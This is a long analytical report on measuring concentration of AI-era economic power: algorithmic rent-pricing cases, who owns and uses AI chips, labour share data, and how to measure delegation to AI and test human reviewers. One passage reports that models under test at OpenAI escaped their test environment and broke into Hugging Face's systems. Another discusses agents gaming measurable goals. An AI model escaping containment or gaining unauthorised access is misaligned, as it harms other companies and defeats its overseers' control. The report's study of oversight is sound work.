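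The largest cases so far involve software that many competitors share. Renters in the United States accused dozens of corporate landlords of fixing rents through RealPage's revenue-management software. A federal judge in Tennessee has given final approval to class-action settlements worth about $360 million (Law360, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) quotes a legal expert who said the approval was "not the final word necessarily".

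Other cases continue. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that the attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington and the District of Columbia may still seek fines and injunctions, but the private settlements bar claims on their residents' behalf. RealPage argues that its settlement with the federal government leaves a group of states nothing to pursue in a separate North Carolina case. The states disagree, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge cancelled the March 29, 2027 jury trial date in the District of Columbia's own lawsuit. Settlements end a dispute without a verdict, so the payments do not establish whether or how much the software raised rents.

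The effect of shared pricing software on concentration is easy to calculate. In a city with 100 landlords of equal size, the HHI over landlords is 0.01. If 60 of them always charge what one program recommends and the other 40 decide for themselves, the HHI over whoever sets the rents is 0.36, an effective number of 2.7. The figure would be lower if landlords often overrode the recommendations, so an investigator would need the acceptance rate as well as the customer list.

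For programs that learn separately, some economists propose regulating the pricing rules instead of looking for an agreement. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test an algorithm in simulated markets and flag it if it responds to a rival's price cut in a way that keeps prices high. But an honest competitor would also cut its price immediately, so a test would have to check whether the program returns to a high price afterwards. It would still miss high prices that don't depend on threats. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of such collusion grew, firms in competition cases might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it.

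Officials expect firms to understand the software they use. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in 2026, "'The model did it' is not compliance." But a prominent American law firm advises clients to disclose nothing publicly about their pricing algorithms, because regulators or plaintiffs might treat the disclosure as communication or tacit collusion with competitors. Researchers will often have to infer from prices which sellers use which software, as Assad and colleagues did.

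## Counting compute: who owns the chips, who uses them, who depends on whom

AI chips are easier to trace publicly than pricing software because they are expensive physical goods and their makers report sales to investors. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses these reports to estimate who holds the world's AI computing power, or compute. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined share of Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle at over 70%. The industry calls these five American companies hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Google alone has about a quarter of the world total.

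### From sales figures to owners

Epoch estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mostly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers. Google and Amazon design some of their own chips, called TPUs and Trainium, and through 2025 Epoch assigns all of these to the company that designed them. Nvidia's chips, which provide most of the world's AI compute, are harder to assign. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for a certain share of its data-centre revenue, usually about half, but not how much each of them bought.

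To split that half among companies, Epoch AI uses estimates from financial analysts. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data centres brought in about 88% of the total, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was about 21%. Epoch then checks such figures against capital spending. Meta bought about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre products in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Meta would have spent a smaller fraction of its capital budget on Nvidia products even as AI drove that budget up, so Epoch raised the share to about 13%. Finally, Epoch adjusts for discounts. Hyperscalers pay roughly 5 to 10% less than other buyers, so they get 3 to 6% more chips for their money than the average price implies.

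Estimating other owners' chips requires different evidence. CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips), disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. Epoch uses the ratio of chips to megawatts to help convert CoreWeave's later power figures into chip counts.

Epoch AI adds up different chip models by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for an Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66.

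Peak speed leaves out memory, the links between chips, and software, all of which affect how much work a chip does. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that newer chips can improve much more at running AI models than their raw speed suggests. The choice of unit has only a small effect on the five owners' combined share, however. If every TPU did only three quarters of the work that its peak speed implies, the share would fall by one to two percentage points.

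The count also excludes chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. Epoch separately estimates these at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025. If, as Epoch assumes, they came from server makers and small cloud companies, they don't affect the five owners' share. But they could raise Chinese companies' share from just over 5% to between 7 and 13%. Bogaart and colleagues report a newer count by place of import, in which about 10% of the world's compute has gone to China since 2022 and 72% to the United States.

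### A rise of eight points and a revision of four

Epoch AI estimates that the five owners' share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. It gave lower figures for both dates when it launched the dataset in April 2026.

| Version | Start of 2024 | Latest figure | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | about 60% | about 67% | about 7 points |
| Revised | 63% | 71% | 8 points |

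The revision added about four points to the latest figure, which is half the measured rise. The upward trend remained because the starting figure increased too. But combining the starting figure from the first version with the latest figure from the second would give a rise of 11 points, and the opposite combination would give a rise of 4. Anyone tracking the share over time therefore has to recalculate the entire series from one version of the data, and should keep the old versions to see how large the revisions usually are.

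A second reason for caution about the trend is that Epoch AI has had to extrapolate who bought most of the compute it counts. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so about two thirds of the compute in the count was sold that year. But the analysts' estimates of who bought Nvidia's chips date from 2024 and January 2025.

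Some other evidence points the other way. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's growth came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers. Part of the five owners' gain came instead from Google's own chips, called TPUs. Epoch's figures imply that TPUs grew from roughly 14% to 19% of the world's compute during 2025, which would have raised the five owners' share by about two points if nothing else had changed. Errors of this size don't change the finding that five companies own most of the world's AI chips, but they leave doubt about how fast their share is growing.

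Epoch's figures also put the HHI over owners between about 0.12 and 0.16, an effective number of six to nine owners. Google has about 25%, Meta has about 10%, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together have 36%. CoreWeave, probably the next largest, has about 4%. The HHI stays within that range however Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle divide their share.

That calculation uses ownership shares from the end of 2025, the latest Epoch has published, and the stock of chips has changed a great deal since. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, chips sold during 2026 will make up more than 60% of the world's AI compute by the end of the year. The five owners' share would then be 64% if they bought 60% of the new capacity, and 77% if they bought 80%. The largest companies are still buying. By the third quarter of 2026, the five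 and the rocket company SpaceX were investing at a rate of $1 trillion a year.

Public debate sometimes uses different figures. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reports that Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned that three companies control two thirds of AI compute. On Epoch's estimates, no three owners could hold much more than 60%. Wheeler may have meant compute that companies rent from cloud providers, a market Meta does not sell in.

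### Who runs the chips

Much of this computing power is used by someone other than its owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading AI developers were using in December 2025 to develop models and to run them for customers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Its own figures for electrical power |
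| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's part |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its electrical power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's part |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | The capacity of its known data centres |

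The OpenAI estimate is the most reliable. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch converted this into chips by assuming that OpenAI's mix of chips resembled what Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives a similar figure, 1.64 million.

The other estimates rest on weaker evidence. The figure for Anthropic comes largely from a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) suggests several possible explanations for the gap, such as cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year. For DeepMind, Epoch knows from Google that about half of Google's machine-learning compute served its cloud business,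 but it is guessing that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and 57% of the rest.

The median estimates give an HHI of 0.22 within the group, which corresponds to an effective number of 4.5 developers. Varying the estimates within their 90% ranges gives an HHI from 0.21 to 0.28. Five holders cannot have an HHI below 0.20, so the figure mostly reflects Epoch's decision to study five developers.

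It also tells us nothing about concentration in the world as a whole. The five together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Companies had bought about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install, and Epoch thinks that 12 to 16 million were running. The five therefore used between 38 and 51% of the running total, and their contribution to a worldwide HHI is

0.22 × (share of the world's running compute used by the five)²

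or between 0.03 and 0.06. The full index depends on who used the rest. If thousands of small companies did, it would be hardly any higher. If a single unlisted user had all of it, the index would be at least 0.29.

The ranking also depends on how a user is defined. DeepMind is one part of Google, which also uses AI chips to run its search engine and choose advertisements. On Epoch's assumptions, Google used about 2.3 million H100-equivalents for all its own purposes, well ahead of OpenAI. Meta's recommendation systems and AI lab together used about as much as OpenAI.

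### Renting from a rival

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, so they rank near the bottom by ownership, but OpenAI probably ranked first by use and Anthropic probably third. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, but it rents some of it to Anthropic, which competes with Google DeepMind. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic decides which models run on the rented chips.

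Whether the chips' owner or user has more power depends largely on their contract. While it lasts, the user decides which models to train and which customers to serve. When it ends, the owner can raise the rent, keep the chips for its own lab or offer them to a competitor. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, and both developers have added suppliers since 2025, which makes each supplier easier to replace. To judge how dependent the developers are, an investigator would need to know when the contracts expire and how quickly another supplier could replace the current one, which neither ranking shows.

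The use of compute can also become more concentrated while ownership stays the same. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025. In 2025 it quadrupled, while the world's stock tripled. In Epoch's illustration, two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their share grows by a third each year. They have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. This is arithmetic, not a forecast, and developers with most of the world's chips could not keep growing faster than the total. But if they rented all of those chips from the same five owners, the ownership figures would not change.

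Anthropic has also begun to own some of its computing equipment. Klein (2026) reports in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, the company buys equipment directly and has other companies run it in leased data centres. By early 2026, Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs. Broadcom, which supplies them, has spoken of one gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026. That would be roughly 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Epoch's median estimate of all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. These purchases slightly lower the hyperscalers' share of ownership, but they make Anthropic more powerful by reducing its dependence on suppliers that are also its competitors.

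### Why counting deals makes the industry look dispersed

Epoch's datasets follow a few large companies, while *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) covers about 9,700 organisations. The researchers started with 36 companies and research groups that provide AI models and searched Google, month by month from November 2022, for news of their partnerships, investments and other deals. They then used a language model to extract from more than 13,000 documents who supplies, funds or works with whom. When they checked 50 random entries against their sources, 45 were fully correct, four had sources that could not be checked, and one described a completed deal as a proposal.

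They then calculated concentration among companies, with each company's share based on how many relationships it had.

| What is counted | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, by owner | 0.12 to 0.16 | 6 to 9 |
| Relationships in compute and hardware | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Relationships in AI models | 0.036 | 27.6 |
| All relationships | 0.020 | 51.0 |

The industry looks far less concentrated in the lower rows because every relationship counts equally, whatever its size. In any one month, Amazon's agreement to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic counts no more than a small company's investment in a start-up. Suppose ten suppliers have ten contracts each. One supplier's contracts are worth $9 billion apiece, and those of the other nine suppliers are worth $100 million apiece. The HHI is 0.10 if we count contracts and 0.83 if we count their value. Cen and colleagues expect that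 weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration.

Two other features of the method probably lower the index. If each relationship counts towards the shares of both parties, even a company that takes part in every deal has only half of the total, and the HHI can be as low as 0.25. The search also collects a limited number of results per month for each of the 36 starting organisations, so it may miss more deals by the busiest ones. A relationship counts again in every month that documents mention it, which gives extra weight to companies that are often in the news.

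Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration has been rising, because the Gini coefficient and the share of the top tenth of companies have trended upward. But they report that the effective number also rose, which indicates less concentration. These measures can diverge when many small companies enter. If ninety tiny companies join ten equal ones and together take a tenth of all relationships, the effective number rises from 10 to about 12, while the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.8 and the top tenth's share from 10% to 90%. Two of the three measures then show a sharp rise in concentration, even though the original ten companies' combined share fell from 100% to 90%. The upward trend in the map could therefore come from better coverage of small companies.

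The map is more useful for tracing who depends on whom. Cen and colleagues ranked the companies with SpringRank, a method that places suppliers above their customers as consistently as the links allow. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, ranked highest, although it is not among the fifteen companies with the most supply relationships. American government agencies, Uber and Salesforce were near the bottom. An index of shares would give TSMC little weight, even though a stoppage there could affect almost everyone below it.

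The map's links can also show indirect dependence on a model. In one entry, the Chinese technology company ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, so it would not appear on a list of OpenAI's direct customers. Tracing such links is a first step towards measuring shared-model concentration, but the map does not record how many of ByteDance's decisions involve those models.

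### What could spread compute out

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed models, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A company that runs an open-weight model can move it to another data centre, and the developer cannot change or withdraw it remotely. But the company still needs chips and may rent them from the same five owners. If its competitors all download the same model, shared-model concentration is just as high as if they had all bought access to the same closed one.

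Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that large technology companies benefited from an open internet and then built closed businesses on it. Open-weight models could similarly weaken model developers and strengthen cloud companies.

New owners could reduce concentration more directly. Nvidia invests in neoclouds so that a few very large buyers don't come to dominate the market for its chips. In 2025, 15% of its data-centre revenue came from "sovereign AI", its term for projects that give countries other than the United States more computing capacity of their own. But the neoclouds are also concentrated. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next fifteen neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined.

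Renting chips lets a new developer start without buying a data centre, which can spread the use of compute among more companies. It does not spread ownership, and cloud companies earn more as their customers grow.

### What an AI bust might do

Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a collapse in AI investment, like the railway busts, could let the dominant firms, which have invested the most, absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* points out that large technology companies have enough money to survive short-term losses. A neocloud whose only business is renting out chips has no other profits to rely on when rents fall.

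Epoch's figures give a sense of the possible scale. If the five hyperscalers bought all of CoreWeave's chips, their share of the 2025 stock would rise from 71 to about 75%. If Google bought them all, the HHI over owners would rise by

2 × 0.25 × 0.043 ≈ 0.02

A few purchases like this could concentrate ownership faster than the trend of 2024 and 2025 did, without anyone making a single new chip.

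The argument has weak points. Capital spending already takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, so a bust would hurt them too. They might not want more chips if they could not rent out the ones they had. Cheap second-hand chips and lower rents would also help newcomers. The outcome probably depends on how much the failing companies owe and who is allowed to buy their equipment. Regulators could prepare by recording who owns the large data centres now, including those used as security for loans, so that they would notice if the same few buyers bought one after another.

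### Companies, not AI systems

No dataset yet shows AI systems, rather than companies, controlling compute. Epoch assigns chips to companies or to groups such as Chinese customers, and the supply-chain map links organisations. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 ran models for its customers, but running on a chip does not give a model control over it, because OpenAI's managers can give the same chip to a different model the next day.

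Even a clear case of an AI system acting on its own appears in such data under its developer's name. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Cen and colleagues found 35 documents about the break-in, and their map records it as an incident between OpenAI and Hugging Face. The break-in gave the models unauthorised access to another company's computers, but it is not evidence that AI systems are accumulating a share of the world's compute.

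An investigator would need records from inside data centres to detect such a shift. The software that assigns work to chips could log whether a person or an AI agent requested each job, who approved it, and whether anyone changed the agent's priorities. The share of computing time that agents allocate without human approval would then directly measure delegation. That share could rise from almost nothing to most of the world's compute while each company's share of the chips stayed the same.

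## Income, investment and delegated decisions

Logs from inside data centres would mostly stay private even if companies kept them, but governments already publish quarterly figures on the labour share, the part of income from production that goes to workers rather than owners. In the growth model where machines easily replace people, the labour share falls as capital accumulates, so it is an obvious place to look for AI's effect on economic power. In the United States, it is at or near its lowest level since records began in 1947.

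### A record low

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) defines the labour share as the percentage of output that workers receive in compensation, including benefits. The figure covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of American GDP.

| Quarter | Labour share |
|---|---|
| Fourth of 1960 (the peak) | 66.2% |
| First of 2000 | 63.9% |
| First of 2026 | 53.7% |
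| Second of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third of 2026 | 53.0% |

The peak comes from *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026), which includes a chart showing the share mostly between 54 and 57% since 2010. The figure for 2000 comes from *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). The share has fallen about eleven percentage points since 2000, roughly seven or more of them before businesses began to use language models. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

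The latest figure, 53.0%, is the lowest in the series, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That can be true only if the Bureau has since revised the second quarter's 52.8% to above 53.0%. It probably has, because unit labour costs (pay per unit of output) fell in the third quarter, and the share could have risen only if the prices of business output had fallen even faster.

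Revisions of this size are normal, so a change of a few tenths of a point from one quarter to the next means little. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed, reported a first-quarter labour share of 54.1%, which was later revised to 53.7%. Quartz (2026) reported that growth in output per hour for the same quarter was revised from 0.8% to 0.3% in June. By September it was back at 0.8%.

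*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) gives a lower figure. It puts employee compensation at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, with 2026 on course to be the first year since 1929 in which the share is below half. This measure covers the whole economy and excludes what self-employed people earn from their own work, so comparing it with the 63.9% for 2000 would overstate the fall as fourteen points instead of eleven.

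The Bureau does count self-employed people's work, but it has to estimate its value, so it assumes they earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. If a surgeon who owns her practice makes $300 an hour, the Bureau counts only the hourly wage of employees in her sector as labour income and the rest as income from capital. If she sold the practice and stayed on as an employee at $300 an hour, the labour share would rise even though her work and pay would be the same.

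### Prices rose faster than pay

A little algebra shows what moved the share in the past year. Total pay is hourly pay times hours, and the value of output is its price times its quantity, so

labour share = hourly pay / (price of output × output per hour)

If AI let firms produce much more with the same staff and the firms kept the gain, output per hour would grow faster than pay. The Bureau's figures for the business sector, which includes farms, look different.

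| | 2025 compared with 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | +4.5% | +3.5% |
| Output per hour | +2.2% | +2.1% |
| Price of output | +2.4% | +4.7% |
| Labour share (relative change) | about 0 | about −3% |

Output per hour grew at almost the same rate in both columns, but prices rose faster and pay grew more slowly. The drop of about 3% lowered the share by nearly two percentage points. If prices had risen by 2.4% again, with the same pay and productivity, the share would have fallen by only about half a point.

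AI may still have contributed to the recent record low. Makers of chips and electrical equipment may have raised their prices because of strong demand from data centres, and workers who fear replacement may ask for smaller raises. But output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, close to the average of 2.1% since 1947, so the low is not a sign that machines suddenly began to do far more of the work.

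### Data centres that employ few people

In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman argues that AI could also lower the labour share without replacing anyone, because AI spending is crowding out investment elsewhere, especially in housing and manufacturing. A data centre uses a great deal of capital and employs very few people, whereas the same money spent on a factory or an office building would create many more jobs. As investment moves to data centres, demand for labour falls below what it would have been. Krugman expects this to slow wage growth and thinks it could conceivably reduce real wages, but it probably won't cause mass unemployment.

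By the third quarter of 2026, the biggest AI companies were investing a trillion dollars a year, equal to about 3% of American GDP, though they spend part of it abroad. That is enough to matter, but the argument depends on how much of the money would otherwise have gone into factories and houses. If the companies would otherwise have paid it out to shareholders who bought government bonds, the link to jobs is much weaker.

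The employment data so far give the argument mixed support. Hours worked in all nonfarm businesses rose by only 0.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Hours in manufacturing, one of the sectors that should be losing out, rose by 0.5%. All of that growth was in durable goods, which include servers and electrical equipment, and hours in the rest of manufacturing fell. AI investment may therefore be creating factory jobs in some industries while preventing them in others. A factory that isn't built this year also doesn't reduce employment until the year it would have opened.

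Krugman himself says the share of income going to workers was falling rapidly before the AI boom. Economists explain the longer decline in several ways. Companies moved labour-intensive production to countries with lower wages. Unions lost members and bargaining power. Business also shifted towards large, very profitable firms that employ few people for their size, which can lower the national figure even if no firm changes the share it pays its workers. Suppose half of all output comes from firms that pay 70% of it to workers and half from firms that pay 40%. The labour share is then 55%. If the second group grows to 60% of output, the share falls to 52%, so in this case the labour share partly measures firm concentration.

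Phillips quotes the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who found that the return on capital outside the financial sector has been higher since the pandemic than before it. This rise also began before most AI investment, so AI may have added to it but can't have started it. The timing suggests that older causes account for most of the decline since 2000, and that AI contributed at most to the latest part.

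Who receives the income also matters. Krugman objects to treating workers and capitalists as two uniform classes, because a small group of very rich people owns much of the capital. He thinks this makes a falling labour share worse, because the fall also increases that group's political influence, though the income still goes to people.

### Why GDP has no line for AI

National accounts don't report AI's share of GDP, which readers might otherwise use instead of the labour share. The accounts classify income by who receives it and spending by what the buyer acquires, so the same AI work can appear under different headings.

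A hypothetical consulting firm with $10 million in revenue replaces staff who cost it $2 million with AI, either by paying $500,000 for a subscription or by running a model on its own equipment. The firm's value added, which is its contribution to GDP, is its revenue minus what it buys from other firms and uses up.

| Millions of dollars | Before | AI by subscription | AI on own equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
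| Revenue | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Purchased services | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Value added | 9 | 8.5 | 9 |
| Wages | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Profit and depreciation | 3 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Labour share | 67% | 47% | 44% |

When the consulting firm subscribes, AI is a purchased business service. The half million is subtracted from the firm's value added and counted as value added by the AI company and its suppliers. When the firm uses its own equipment, the chips count as investment at purchase, and what they later produce counts as income from capital. (The last column ignores electricity.) In both cases, most of the saving is recorded as the consulting firm's profit, in the same line as profit from a good brand name or a cheap lease.

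AI's contribution here could reasonably be measured as the $500,000 the firm paid for it, the $2 million the same work used to cost, or the $1.5 million rise in profit. Each figure measures something slightly different, and none appears in the accounts as AI. If competitors also adopt AI and prices fall by $1.5 million, clients get the benefit and the firm's profit returns to its original level.

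Investment is easier to count, but it measures what companies spend in the hope that AI will be useful. American spending on imported chips, for instance, counts as investment but is subtracted as an import, so it adds little to GDP at the time. Broader totals are even rougher measures. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) uses a figure of $252.3 billion for corporate AI investment in 2024, but only as a broad signal of where capital is going, not as a direct measure of new productive capital.

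Statistical agencies could find out how much firms pay for AI by asking them to report AI subscriptions and AI equipment separately, but these figures would not show which decisions firms let AI make.

### What counts as Claude's work

Company records come closer to measuring delegation. In September 2026, the AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributions at its developer, Anthropic, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The figure measures authorship of the code that went into the company's projects. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line.

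According to the same filing, the daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. If an engineer still wrote as much by hand as in 2024 and Claude added 44 times that amount, Claude's share would be 44/45, or about 98%, even though the engineer had given up no work. An AI's share of the code can therefore become very high without any work passing from people to machines. Some work probably did pass to Claude, since Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing, but the 90% figure doesn't show how much.

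In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so the result would be too high if a Claude model overrated Claude's role. If the same model and instructions produced both months' ratings, the increase is more reliable than the 26% figure, because the same bias would have inflated February's figure too. Researchers could check the 26% figure by having people classify a random sample of the projects without knowing the model's ratings.

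"Led" is closer to delegation than "wrote" because someone who leads a project decides what to try next and when to give up, while someone who writes code may be following another person's detailed plan. But supervision can range from debating the plan every day to glancing at a summary, and the 26% figure is compatible with both.

Researchers can also use usage logs to separate tasks that a person hands over whole from tasks that a person and a model do jointly. A user who asks for a finished report and then leaves has handed the task over, while one who drafts, asks for criticism and redrafts has worked jointly. This distinction describes the form of the conversation better than it describes who has control, since the first user may check every figure in the report and the second may accept every suggestion. Gondauri and Batiashvili note that harmonised data on delegated tasks and human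 overrides are not yet available worldwide, so they study preconditions such as adoption, robots and electricity use, and state that they do not measure full delegation.

The amount of money agents spend without asking their owners would be a stricter measure, because a payment commits the owner. Project Deal is a small example. Its Claude agents closed deals without checking with their owners, although the owners had consented in advance. In ordinary business, a bank statement names the account holder but doesn't show whether a person or an agent chose the purchase.

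Counting purchases and counting dollars can give opposite impressions of how much has been delegated. If an agent makes 1,000 purchases of $40 on its own and a manager approves two of $30,000, 99.8% of the purchases went through without approval but only 40% of the money did. The rules also matter, because a manager who sets a spending limit, reads the monthly list and can cancel the agent's access has delegated the purchases but kept a good deal of authority over them.

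### Using AI without losing control

The objection that adoption isn't disempowerment applies to nearly all these figures. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily have lost power, and many would welcome the help. The post doesn't claim that they would gain control, though some clearly could. For example, a biologist who could never program can now get exactly the analysis she wants without waiting for a colleague.

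Having more options is not enough, however. In the post's example, an AI hands you a remote control for the universe but doesn't tell you what the buttons do. In Tarsney's terms, you can choose from an enormous range of outcomes but can't choose any of them on purpose. Similarly, the post says that an artist who can realise a particular vision is empowered, while prompting a current AI model is more like curating what it happens to produce. One reply compares this with a musical instrument, which lets a player make and compose things that the voice alone could not. A pianist relies heavily on the piano but knows what each key will do.

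The post suggests adding other evidence to the adoption figures, starting with interviews and self-reports. These are easy to collect and can reveal things that logs don't record, such as an employee who disagrees with the system but feels unable to override it. But people often don't know what they have lost. In Project Deal, people with the weaker agent got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair. The investors in Christiano's story would also say that they were in charge.

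Another test is whether people can predict what the system will do. Before seeing the agent's decision, a purchasing manager could write down which supplier she expects it to choose. Suppose she is right in 45 of 50 cases, or 90%. In the fifty-firm story, always naming the leading supplier would give 32 correct answers. She got 13 more right than that, out of a possible 18, so a fairer score is 72%.

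Being able to predict a system's behaviour doesn't show that someone controls it, since people can predict the tide but can't change it. The manager should therefore also predict what would happen if she altered an instruction, then alter it and check. She shouldn't expect to predict everything the system does, because people use it to find answers they wouldn't. The post refers to predicting *important* attributes of a system's behaviour. For example, a manager may not know which supplier the agent will pick, but she should know whether it would ever pick one that breaks the law.

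### Sending reviewers cases they ought to reject

Many firms have a person approve what AI recommends, but that person may approve everything without looking. The LessWrong post proposes testing for this by sending reviewers examples they should flag and counting how many they miss.

Planting bad recommendations among the real ones tests a reviewer better than looking at approval rates. Suppose 1% of an AI system's recommendations are bad. A perfect reviewer approves 99% of all recommendations and a reviewer who approves everything without reading approves 100%, which would be hard to tell apart in a month's records. When bad recommendations are planted, the perfect reviewer rejects all of them and the other rejects none.

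A firm needs only a small number of test cases to detect a reviewer who rubber-stamps recommendations. If a reviewer approves all of twenty planted errors, we can be 95% confident that the reviewer would catch fewer than 14% of such errors in general. The firm also has to count how often the reviewer rejects good recommendations, because someone who rejects 40% of the bad ones and 38% of the good ones isn't really telling them apart. The planted cases should look like ordinary work, and the firm must remove them before anyone acts on them.

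Someone who has written a paper on oversight failures thinks, in a reply to the post, that the test would catch many problems but would concentrate on errors that are expected and easy to stage. It would also miss failures caused by the institution. A reviewer may recognise a bad decision but keep quiet because flagging it creates legal liability, or may flag it correctly and wait three weeks for an answer. This part can be fixed by continuing the planted case after the reviewer flags it and recording whether anyone stops the decision in time.

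Human approval was not always careful before AI. Managers signed expense claims they hadn't read, and boards approved plans from executives they trusted. If reviewers catch 40% of the errors in recommendations they think came from an AI, the firm therefore can't conclude much about AI's effect until it runs the same test on recommendations from people. Catching 70% when they think a colleague made the recommendation would suggest that reviewers check AI recommendations less carefully.

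### More output than people can check

Reviewers may fail these tests because they have too much to review. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic theory on this problem. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time, which doesn't become cheaper in the same way. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that this gap helps explain why the first AI products to become popular were those that produced images, chat replies or a few lines of code, which a person can judge within seconds.

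The two costs sort all work into four kinds.

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The runaway risk zone is worrying because a firm that deploys unchecked agents there keeps the savings, while others bear part of any damage. Deployment can therefore be rational for each firm but harmful overall. Output looks high because the agents satisfy whatever the firm measures, even when they miss what people wanted. Christiano raises a very similar concern about measurable goals.

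Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good reviewers to shrink. People become expert by doing routine work as juniors, and AI takes over the routine work first. Senior experts meanwhile turn their experience into training data for the systems that may replace them. A firm with a careful review process today could have nobody qualified to run it in fifteen years.

Suppose Anthropic's engineers had just enough time in 2024 to read all the code they produced. With 45 times as much code, as in Anthropic's figures, and the same reading speed and review time, they could read about 2% of it. Spending five times as long on review would raise that to 11%.

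But reviewers seldom need to check everything. A factory tests a sample of its products, and the precision of the estimate depends far more on the size of the sample than on the total output. With 1,500 randomly chosen cases, a reviewer can estimate an error rate of 1% to within about half a point, whether the system handled a hundred thousand cases or a billion. Sampling is a good reply to the theory where errors are frequent and each does little harm, but it fails for rare disasters. An error that occurs once in 100,000 cases has only a 1.5% chance of appearing in that sample.

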